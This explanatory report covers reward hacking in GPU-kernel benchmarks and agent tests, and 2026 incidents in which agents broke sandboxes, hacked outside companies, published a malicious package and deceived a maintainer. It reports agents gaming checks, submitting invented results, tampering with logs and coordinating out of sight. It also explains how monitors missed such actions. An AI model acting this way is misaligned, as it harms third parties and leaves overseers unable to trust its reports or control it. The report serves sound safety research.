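Baronio and colleagues found a less obvious fault in KernelBench itself. The test ran the reference program first, and the new kernel could then receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would pass. They fixed this by running the new kernel before the reference.

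With these changes, training raised the share of new tasks for which the model produced at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%. The test covered 100 tasks, with 16 attempts at each and up to eight versions per attempt. The best kernels averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed, up from 0.53 before training. These speeds apply only to the input sizes in the tests, and a typical single attempt was still much slower than PyTorch.

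*KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists more exploits from other groups' work. Some models wrote a genuine kernel but never ran it. Others ran the computation on one of the GPU's queues while the timer tracked another, so the timer stopped too early. The developers report that "even when we patch known exploits, new ones emerge", and that these are often harder to detect. They recommend that people inspect any high-scoring kernel, even if it passes the automatic checks.

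### Lazy kernels

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploits from "lazy optimization". A lazy kernel is correct and correctly timed, but it speeds up a part of the program that hardly matters.

Suppose a 10-millisecond program spends 9.9 milliseconds on a convolution (a heavy operation common in image networks) and 0.1 on a sum. Even a kernel that made the sum instantaneous would speed up the program by only 1%. It would score 1.31 under Kevin's formula, with little risk of the errors that come from rewriting the convolution. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's time on the GPU.

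An exploit makes the measurement false, so the test needs fixing. Lazy kernels are safe to use but worth little, and the remedy for them is to give larger improvements more reward. Liu and colleagues changed both the test and the reward.

To catch exploits, the test software records which kernels run and marks a program as incorrect if none does. It also runs every program in both PyTorch's mode for training networks and its mode for using them, because one exploit had skipped the real computation in training mode. During training, the share of programs that used an exploit on Level 2 tasks fell from about 20% to 3%. In a comparison run without the check, progress stopped after about 50 training steps.

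Against laziness, they added a term for the share of the program's GPU time spent in the model's own kernels:

reward = 1 + speedup + (time in the model's kernels ÷ total GPU time) if correct, and 0 if not

The reward caps the speedup at 3, so a single timing error can't produce an enormous reward. Training also discarded most programs in which the model's kernels took up less than about a third of the time. In one program that fused most of its operations, they took up 86%.

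After the full training, an 8-billion-parameter model produced kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch in 20.0% of attempts at Level 2, up from 5.6%. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 25.6%, close to the 28.6% of GPT-5, a much larger model. Most of this advantage over PyTorch disappeared when Liu and colleagues turned on PyTorch's own optimizing compiler. Only 1.9% of the 14-billion-parameter model's kernels then beat PyTorch by the same margin, compared with 3.6% of GPT-5's.

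### Agents that cheat with other tools

Agents that work through a shell have many more ways to get a high score, because they may be able to access the test's own files. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models a shell and a Python interpreter in a sandbox. The tasks involved cleaning data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding lost records. Each task had an honest solution and some natural shortcuts.

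In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain record numbers. It found a file meant for the grader that already listed them, and copied it. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented figures.

Thaman scored correctness and cheating separately, so the copied answer counted both as correct and as an exploit. "Hard" versions of the tasks left the same shortcuts open but made the legitimate solution longer.

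| Model | Main training after pretraining | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mixed, including safety training | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mixed, including safety training | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed, including safety training | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mostly imitation of examples | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | Mostly reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 19.6% |
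| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share the same design and pretraining, so comparing them is the best available test of whether reinforcement learning increases cheating. Thaman calls the gap between them strong evidence but not proof, because the rest of their later training also differed. Results from the Claude models suggest that other training can suppress cheating, at least on tasks that are manageable to solve honestly.

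Cheating also rose sharply in chains of five or more linked tasks. The fifth task was the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself. Where models showed their reasoning, they explicitly justified 72% of the exploits, usually as a way to save time. A monitor reading that reasoning would have found no such justification for the other 28%.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports later tests of newer models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In these cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden piece of text without breaking stated rules. Every model AISI tested for this behaviour tried to cheat. In 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%.

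A cheating rate depends heavily on the test, so o3's 11.8% in Thaman's tests and GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% in AISI's don't show that OpenAI's models have hardly changed. Thaman cut the average from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing any model, by hiding the grader's files and checking the work more strictly, and the models solved just as many tasks. Thaman and AISI also defined cheating differently. AISI counts any attempt to go outside a task's rules, while Thaman's instructions didn't mention cheating and his software looked for particular kinds of exploit in the logs. Rankings within one test are more informative because every model faces the same tasks. None of these figures estimates how often models cheat in ordinary use.

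### Whether cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests also becomes less trustworthy in general. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments. As they expected, it learned to cheat.

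They then tested the model for behaviour that its training had never rewarded. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to help write code for the study itself, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. After further training on human ratings, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work, so ordinary conversation would not have revealed the problem.

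The most effective mitigation was telling the model during training that exploiting the test was allowed, which researchers call an *inoculation prompt*. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved far less elsewhere. Strict warnings against cheating made it misbehave more. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission no longer links exploiting a test with wrongdoing, so learning to cheat doesn't also lead it towards deception and sabotage. Anthropic says it uses this method when training Claude, in case its developers miss an exploit.

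The experiment shows that learned cheating can spread to other behaviour. It doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the hints. An inoculation prompt leaves the cheating in place, and it may not fully remove the wider misbehaviour either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide this misbehaviour behind "contextual triggers", so that it returns in settings that resemble the training.

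In a larger experiment, the misbehavior spread more narrowly. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and stole passwords to get at an answer key, which it had never done before this training. But the trained model appeared well behaved wherever there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself.

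The two results conflict on sabotage, so it is unclear which habits spread. The before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of cheating from that of the extra reinforcement learning. Separating them would require a second model trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. But both experiments show that a model can pass ordinary tests of its behaviour and still cause harm when a score is at stake.

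### Closing the loopholes

Physics provides one check on kernels that no program can get round. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works through the multiplication of two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns on Nvidia's H100 GPU:

- The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. At the chip's maximum rate of 990 trillion per second, that needs at least 0.138 milliseconds.
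- The kernel has to move about 100 million bytes to and from memory. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, that needs at least 0.03 milliseconds.

The two can overlap, so the larger figure is the minimum running time, and any kernel that seems to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds hasn't done the work. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds, a kernel that does the work can be at most 1.45 times as fast, so a claimed speedup of 10 times must be false. A false claim of 1.3 times would still pass, so this check is best at catching large errors such as Sakana AI's.

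Hidden tests catch a different set of exploits, such as kernels that work for only one input size. Lange and colleagues' replacement for KernelBench varies the inputs and starting values and times each kernel in several ways. *EvilGenie* (2025) studies held-out tests and language-model judges as ways to detect cheating by coding agents. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a separate set of real tasks to measure whether higher scores reflect better code.

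Testing on new inputs would not have exposed the memory fault that Baronio and colleagues found, because the right answer was already in memory whatever the input. A hidden test also loses some of its value if its results feed into the reward, because the model can still learn by trial and error what passes. Developers therefore need some tests that they use only for measurement.

Penalties work if detection is reliable enough. In the three-kernel example, suppose a checker catches the exploit with probability d and sets its reward to 0. The exploit's average reward is then 30 × (1 − d), so d must exceed two-thirds for the honest kernel, which gets 10, to do better. Capping rewards at 12 lowers that threshold to one-sixth.

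How often a model cheats also depends on what the checker looks at. AutoTriton, an earlier system, gave no reward to programs that lacked the marker for a kernel in Triton, a GPU programming language. Its model learned to include a marked kernel and never call it, and when Liu and colleagues tested its Level 1 programs, about 10% still cheated. With their own check on which kernels actually ran, the figure was 1.7%.

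A person or another model can review kernels for cheating that automatic rules miss. In *StitchCUDA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade each kernel from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including honesty and how much of the program the kernel optimized. If the model found serious cheating, the reward was set to 0. Otherwise, the grades raised or lowered it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applied a similar review to Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, it started with the fastest kernel that had passed the tests and moved to the next fastest whenever one cheated or merely called PyTorch. Such reviewers make mistakes. Lange and colleagues' language-model checkers for ordinary kernel errors were right 73% to 82% of the time.

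### When the shortcut is a fair reading

Some apparent hacks are reasonable answers to a badly stated task. One pattern in KernelBench that the evaluation group METR objected to was taking the average of a softmax, which turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. Their average is always 1/n, so a kernel that skips the calculation and returns 1/n is correct, and a good engineer might write one.

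Laziness is just as hard to classify. Baronio and colleagues told their model to replace PyTorch's operations, and they counted it as reward hacking when the model left the convolution to PyTorch. But Liu and colleagues point out that Nvidia's library already handles convolutions extremely well. An engineer who only wanted a fast program would often keep the library's convolution and fuse the other operations.

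When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often called it permitted. AISI thinks they may sometimes have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence of deceit, and asking models whether they cheated is a poor way to find out.

The objection doesn't cover every case, because an empty file with invented figures doesn't satisfy "train a model and report its accuracy" under any reading. Even a reasonable excuse doesn't change the effect on training, since the update reinforces whatever earned the reward.

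Clearer tasks help with the ambiguous cases, as long as the reward changes along with the wording. KernelBench's developers rewrote tasks whose steps cancelled out or whose outputs were almost zero, and enlarged tasks that finished too quickly to time properly. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

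## Agents that acted on real systems during training and tests

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AISI disclosed cases in which language-model agents acted against real companies or people who had no part in the training or tests.

Most of these cases began as *capture-the-flag* exercises. The agent receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target computer to find hidden text, the flag. It isn't limited to a fixed list of commands, and it receives output from whichever computers it reaches. The score depends on whether the agent finds the flag, not on what else it does.

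Three things can stop a bad choice: a sandbox that cuts the agent off from outside computers, an instruction that sets limits, and the agent's own decision to stop. Released models also have filters against hacking, but testers usually turn these off to measure what a model can do.

### OpenAI's agents and their message board

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it didn't plan to release. Many of the training environments had no internet access and gave agents no way to communicate. But agents could install software through an internal package service, and they found ways to misuse it to message each other and reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first note on the service on May 12, asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the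 internet.

One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident didn't know how much it mattered. When heavy use by agents crashed the package service on July 4, the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. Cybersecurity tests then resumed, and by July 8 agents had restored the message board and the internet access.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a given program. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents looked for solutions elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that used the board between July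 7 and 13. Some agents tried to tamper with logs so that the scorer would accept their cheating.

The agents made different choices in the same sandbox. One wrote that attacking another company was "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. Another hesitated for the same reason until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it took this as authorization. Others read the board and refused to take part.

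The break-in didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the flag by cheating, but they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

Training probably contributed. In one of the training runs that produced the main model, agents tried to probe the test environment and sent each other unauthorized messages more often over time. OpenAI says training reinforced the probing. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package used a flaw in the testing interface to get the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

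### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases found in that search. A fourth turned up in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Irregular, an outside testing company, had built all four exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so no model had to break out of the test environment to get online. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

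| Model | Further problem with the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model broke its own target by accident, and the command for giving up didn't work | Entered an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Downloaded the real company's user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
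| Claude Mythos 5 | Solving the task may have required publishing a software package | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring system | It recognized a real company and stopped |

In July, Anthropic called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying the models had believed that everything they reached was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote. It now found two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

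The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so at only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognize signs of a real system, but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

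Anthropic also replayed the run with altered evidence. When the model saw stronger signs of a real network just before committing to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, as it had without those signs. It stopped publishing the package by its original route only when told plainly that the computer was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

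Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but wrongly inferred that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. When researchers paused the run and asked whether the model had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had granted the authorization, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate at which the model engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

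The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it seems, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

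In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. The models' explanations may still be unreliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer. Tools for examining the model's internal activity also showed weak signs of doubts that it hadn't written down.

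### The cases at AISI, Meta and Google

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

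In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. Anthropic's finding of no concealment doesn't cover this case, in which a model that also appears in Anthropic's four cases plainly deceived an outsider.

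Nobody had told these agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. Some prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI says agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

On August 5, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

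Google's case happened earlier but became public later. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular, and reportedly took no information. Google confirmed this in September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying that the model had accessed websites "it thought were part of the test". In July, Anthropic had made a similar claim about its own models, which it withdrew after closer study, so Google's claim needs the same study before readers can rely on it.

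### Faulty set-ups and careless agents

| Case | Sandbox | Instruction | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct internet access, but agents found a way out | Exploit a given program | Some agents continued despite doubts, others refused |
| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | Find the flag, with a false statement that there was no internet access | Three models carried on, one stopped late |
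| AISI | Internet access allowed on purpose | Solve the challenge, with no rule against involving outsiders | Agents in 10 of 122 runs targeted outsiders |
| Meta | Left open by mistake | Complete a cybersecurity test | Broke into another company's service |
| Google | Left open by mistake | Complete a capture-the-flag exercise | Entered three companies' systems, believing them part of the test (Google's account) |

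Human error explains much of what happened in these incidents. Anthropic believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been sealed as intended. Its prompts asked the models to attack something and gave them false information about where they were. Such exercises often include realistic details, so looking real doesn't prove that a target is real. CyberScoop quotes Irregular's view that the models mostly believed they were in simulations. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all came from Irregular's tests, so they are not independent evidence of how often sandboxes fail.

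Several models also had no way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and added a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. Instructions also matter. OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

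But a faulty set-up can't explain why models behaved differently in the same situation. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, Mythos 5 held back only about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always held back. Newer models weren't always better, since Opus 5 almost never held back in replays from the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours. These tests also cover only one turn, and each model has to continue another model's work.

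In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The models that caused harm correctly described something about the situation as fake, so the figures may overstate how often they would harm a target they treated as real.

The false statement about internet access is a fair excuse for a model's first contact with a real system, but a much weaker one for the hours that followed. Mythos 5 searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is hard to mistake for part of an exercise. A careful agent would also stop before it was certain that a target was real. At one point in the replays, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Even if that figure were accurate, one in 20 such decisions would hit a real system. When asked why it was proceeding anyway,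 the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%.

Models have some reason to guess that they are in a simulation, because most of their training takes place in one. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying that a website or application was fake. It was right that they were fake, but the habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell simulated systems from real ones.

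Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on deliberately impossible tasks, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It released a version trained without these tasks, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably made the model less safe, though it hasn't found a single cause for the behaviour.

### Changes to the tests

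Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside companies that test its unreleased models without the usual filters:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Testers first have the model look for ways out under close supervision.
- They confirm that the task has a solution, because agents search more widely when a target is offline.
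- The prompt lists what is in and out of scope. It tells the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that there is no internet.
- A monitor follows each run and ends it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken. If one of its most severe alerts goes off, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

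A written scope is a weak safeguard by itself. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, but this fell to 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule at the top of the prompt could have much less effect by the end.

Monitoring works better, but how well depends on what the monitor reads. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own cases. But another of its new monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic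 removed the reasoning, leaving only the prompts, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

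## The argument that open-ended software use undermines oversight

In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January. Nobody had noticed for seven months, although Anthropic had kept a transcript of the run. A general argument treats such lapses as a predictable result of giving a capable network general software and a loose goal. It has four premises and a conclusion:

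1. Training on outcomes reinforces whatever produced the desired effect, whether or not people would approve of the method.
2. A network that can run general software can do more than tests of the network alone reveal.
3. For many open-ended goals, more access, more resources and more running time help.
4. Overseers can see an agent's commands and their results but not reliably its reasons, and there are too many commands to read.
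5. A serious error or a harmful aim could therefore do irreversible damage before anyone intervenes.

The conclusion is that such damage could happen, not that it is likely. It covers plain mistakes as well as harmful aims.

### Training for effects

If a reward only counts passed tests, an agent gets the same reinforcement for rewriting the tests as for repairing the program. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the broader argument that the available training methods reward any cheating a model can get away with. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose programs sometimes returned the exact values needed to pass a test instead of solving the problem.

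Developers can reward the method too. Compiler-R1 earned a bonus for following its prescribed procedure, and Liu and colleagues gave no reward to GPU programs that never ran the model's own kernel. Language models also learn from human text and safety training, which can discourage cheating. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler raises a different objection, arguing that systems trained by reinforcement learning don't seek rewards. Training uses the reward to adjust the network, and the finished network need not aim to raise it.

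These objections show that outcome training is one influence among several, but it remains an influence even when designers also reward the method, because they can reward only what they thought to check. Anthropic found that its models would cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as one would expect if the premise were true. These incidents alone can't show that outcome training was the cause.

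### Abilities that depend on software

When a network has a small weakness that a tool can fix, testing the network alone can badly underestimate what the two can do together. Suppose a problem needs 20 multiplications, and a model sets up every step correctly but gets each multiplication right only 90% of the time. Alone, it solves 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of such problems. With a calculator, it solves nearly all of them.

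Developers now test the network and its software together. This works well for a narrow action set, because testers can examine the same system that people will use. But an agent with an open action set can install programs that the testers didn't include, or use what other agents have left for it, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists related limitations in the company's own evidence. Its models might have stronger "covert capabilities" than the company believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

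Relying on software also has an advantage, because taking away a tool immediately removes the ability it provides, whereas nobody can reliably remove a single skill from a network's parameters. Drexler similarly argues that supplying capabilities from outside a network can limit the ones it develops inside.

### Instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different goals have many useful steps in common. A system proving a theorem, one raising a company's sales and one tracking a disease would all do better with more computing power, more passwords and more time before someone switches them off. These things would help even if the systems did not value them for their own sake.

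Drexler objects that not all goals lead to such steps, and that systems with bounded goals can do a wide range of useful work. Suppose a search has a 10% chance of succeeding in each hour of computing. Its chance of success within N hours is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 65% after 10 hours, 88% after 20 and 98.5% after 40. The 41st hour adds only 0.15 percentage points, so the agent would gain almost nothing from continuing. A goal such as "earn as much as possible" may have no such limit. If every hour of computing earns $5 and costs $2, the agent gains $3 from each additional hour, however many it has already used.

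But a goal with a definite end doesn't limit the means of reaching it. The capture-the-flag exercises of 2026 had an exact finishing point, and some agents still went into outside systems to look for the flag. Extra access helps a stuck agent most, because it can raise the chance of success from zero. The premise therefore also covers some bounded tasks, but it is weakest for those the agent can already do without extra access.

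An agent may also never take an action that would be useful to it. A policy seeks more access only if training has reinforced doing so, or if its reasoning about a task leads it to. Drexler compares these tendencies to tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light, and says that having tropisms is different from having a will. The distinction matters for predicting behaviour in new situations, but these tendencies can cause damage even in a system without a will.

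### Logs and their readers

The best objection to the fourth premise is that commands to outside software are easier to inspect than calculations inside a network. When a model uses a calculator to divide 400 by 1,400, the log shows the calculation and the answer, whereas division inside the network leaves a long list of unlabeled numbers. A search query likewise shows what the model was looking for. This suggests that software use helps oversight, and that a ban would move the same work into the network, where nobody can read it.

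Logs did prove useful in 2026, when Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after finding the January incident. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. People could not have done this review. At one minute per transcript and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need 77 years to read the 9.2 million and about 4,000 years to read all 481 million.

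Keeping records doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the relevant ones. Anthropic missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the January run, in its first search. The company found them while assembling transcripts for METR.

Logs are also better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. The same command could copy a customer database for a backup or for a theft. A model's written reasoning often helps distinguish them, but it isn't always a full account. People can therefore see more than the premise implies, though it is right about how much they can read. Having another AI system do the reading solves the problem of volume, but people then have to find out how far they can trust that system.

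### Time to intervene

Software can act too fast for people to oversee it, even when no trained network is involved. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost a fortune in 2012 when its hand-written trading software malfunctioned. Firms in that business would be too slow to compete if people checked each trade, so losses can mount before anyone understands the fault.

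Language-model agents are slower than trading software but still fast by human standards. An agent that issues a command every two seconds issues 900 in the half hour OpenAI allows its staff for checking a severe alert. Rare errors also become likely over many commands. If one command in a million does serious harm, and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful command in a million.

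Much of this harm is reversible. Programmers can restore earlier versions of their code, and companies can recover deleted files from backups. But nobody can recall private data once strangers have copied it, or undo the effects of a malicious software package on the computers that ran it. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic therefore treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe of either kind, whether from known forms of misalignment or from hidden forms that appear only in certain contexts.

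Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards against severe, undetected misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case, and relies more on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. This claim is hard to check because the misalignment would, by definition, be undetected.

### Do trained systems have lasting goals?

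The argument becomes much more serious if agents have goals that persist from one task to the next. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. The institute holds that an AI far more capable than people is very likely to be goal-directed and very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

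Others doubt that goals come automatically with ability. Drexler argues that high intelligence doesn't imply the pursuit of broad aims, and that a system made of many goal-directed parts need not have a single overall goal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in 2012 that much writing on the subject assumed what it set out to prove. Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives of AI systems, for example, defined an AI as something that has goals and acts on them.

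Evidence from current models is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He wrote that, if he had to choose, he would probably pick Claude 3 Opus's considered values over an average human's, but he was still very worried about future models.

In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), Rohan Subramani gives a 90% probability that today's systems try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he gives an 80% probability that this will stay true up to the first superintelligent systems, for a combined probability of 72%. Even then, he thinks misalignment would have more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because of what such systems might do on the remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed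 and attributed most of the risk to systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about today's systems would also be true of enslaved people, who may do as they are told without sharing their owners' aims.

The five-step argument holds under either answer, because an agent that pursues one task through nearly 2,000 actions, as Mythos 5 did in 2026, is goal-directed for long enough to do damage. The answer does affect how far the damage could go. A mistaken agent causes harm until its task ends or someone corrects it, while an agent with a lasting harmful goal would have a reason to resist correction and to try again in its next task.

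### Building only advisers

One proposal is to avoid the whole problem by building systems that recommend actions but never carry them out. Holden Karnofsky argued for this in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces that part of the critique. He called such a system a "tool AI", using "tool" to mean an adviser rather than a program that a network operates. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

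Karnofsky described two designs, an agent and an adviser. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then executes that action, while the adviser explains it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. In most software, programmers can separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect an adviser to trick its users, because it contains no instruction to maximize anything.

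He answered the objection that a good adviser would have to act to gather data. The adviser, he said, could treat its data as fixed, or use a small set of safe actions such as queries to Google. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. People could then stop reviewing each kind of step as experience showed it was safe. *Search-R1*, which can only send queries to a fixed copy of Wikipedia, comes close to this design.

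In an example from *Tools versus agents*, a system asked how to "prevent human suffering" might produce two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a person reading both plans from an adviser would reject it. Real plans are rarely so easy to judge. Gwern cites the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, and adds that the more people trust an adviser, the less they check its answers.

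### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern's main reply is that advisers will lose to agents in two ways. One is economic. If people's checks take up a share h of the time a job needs, and the rest of the job becomes s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

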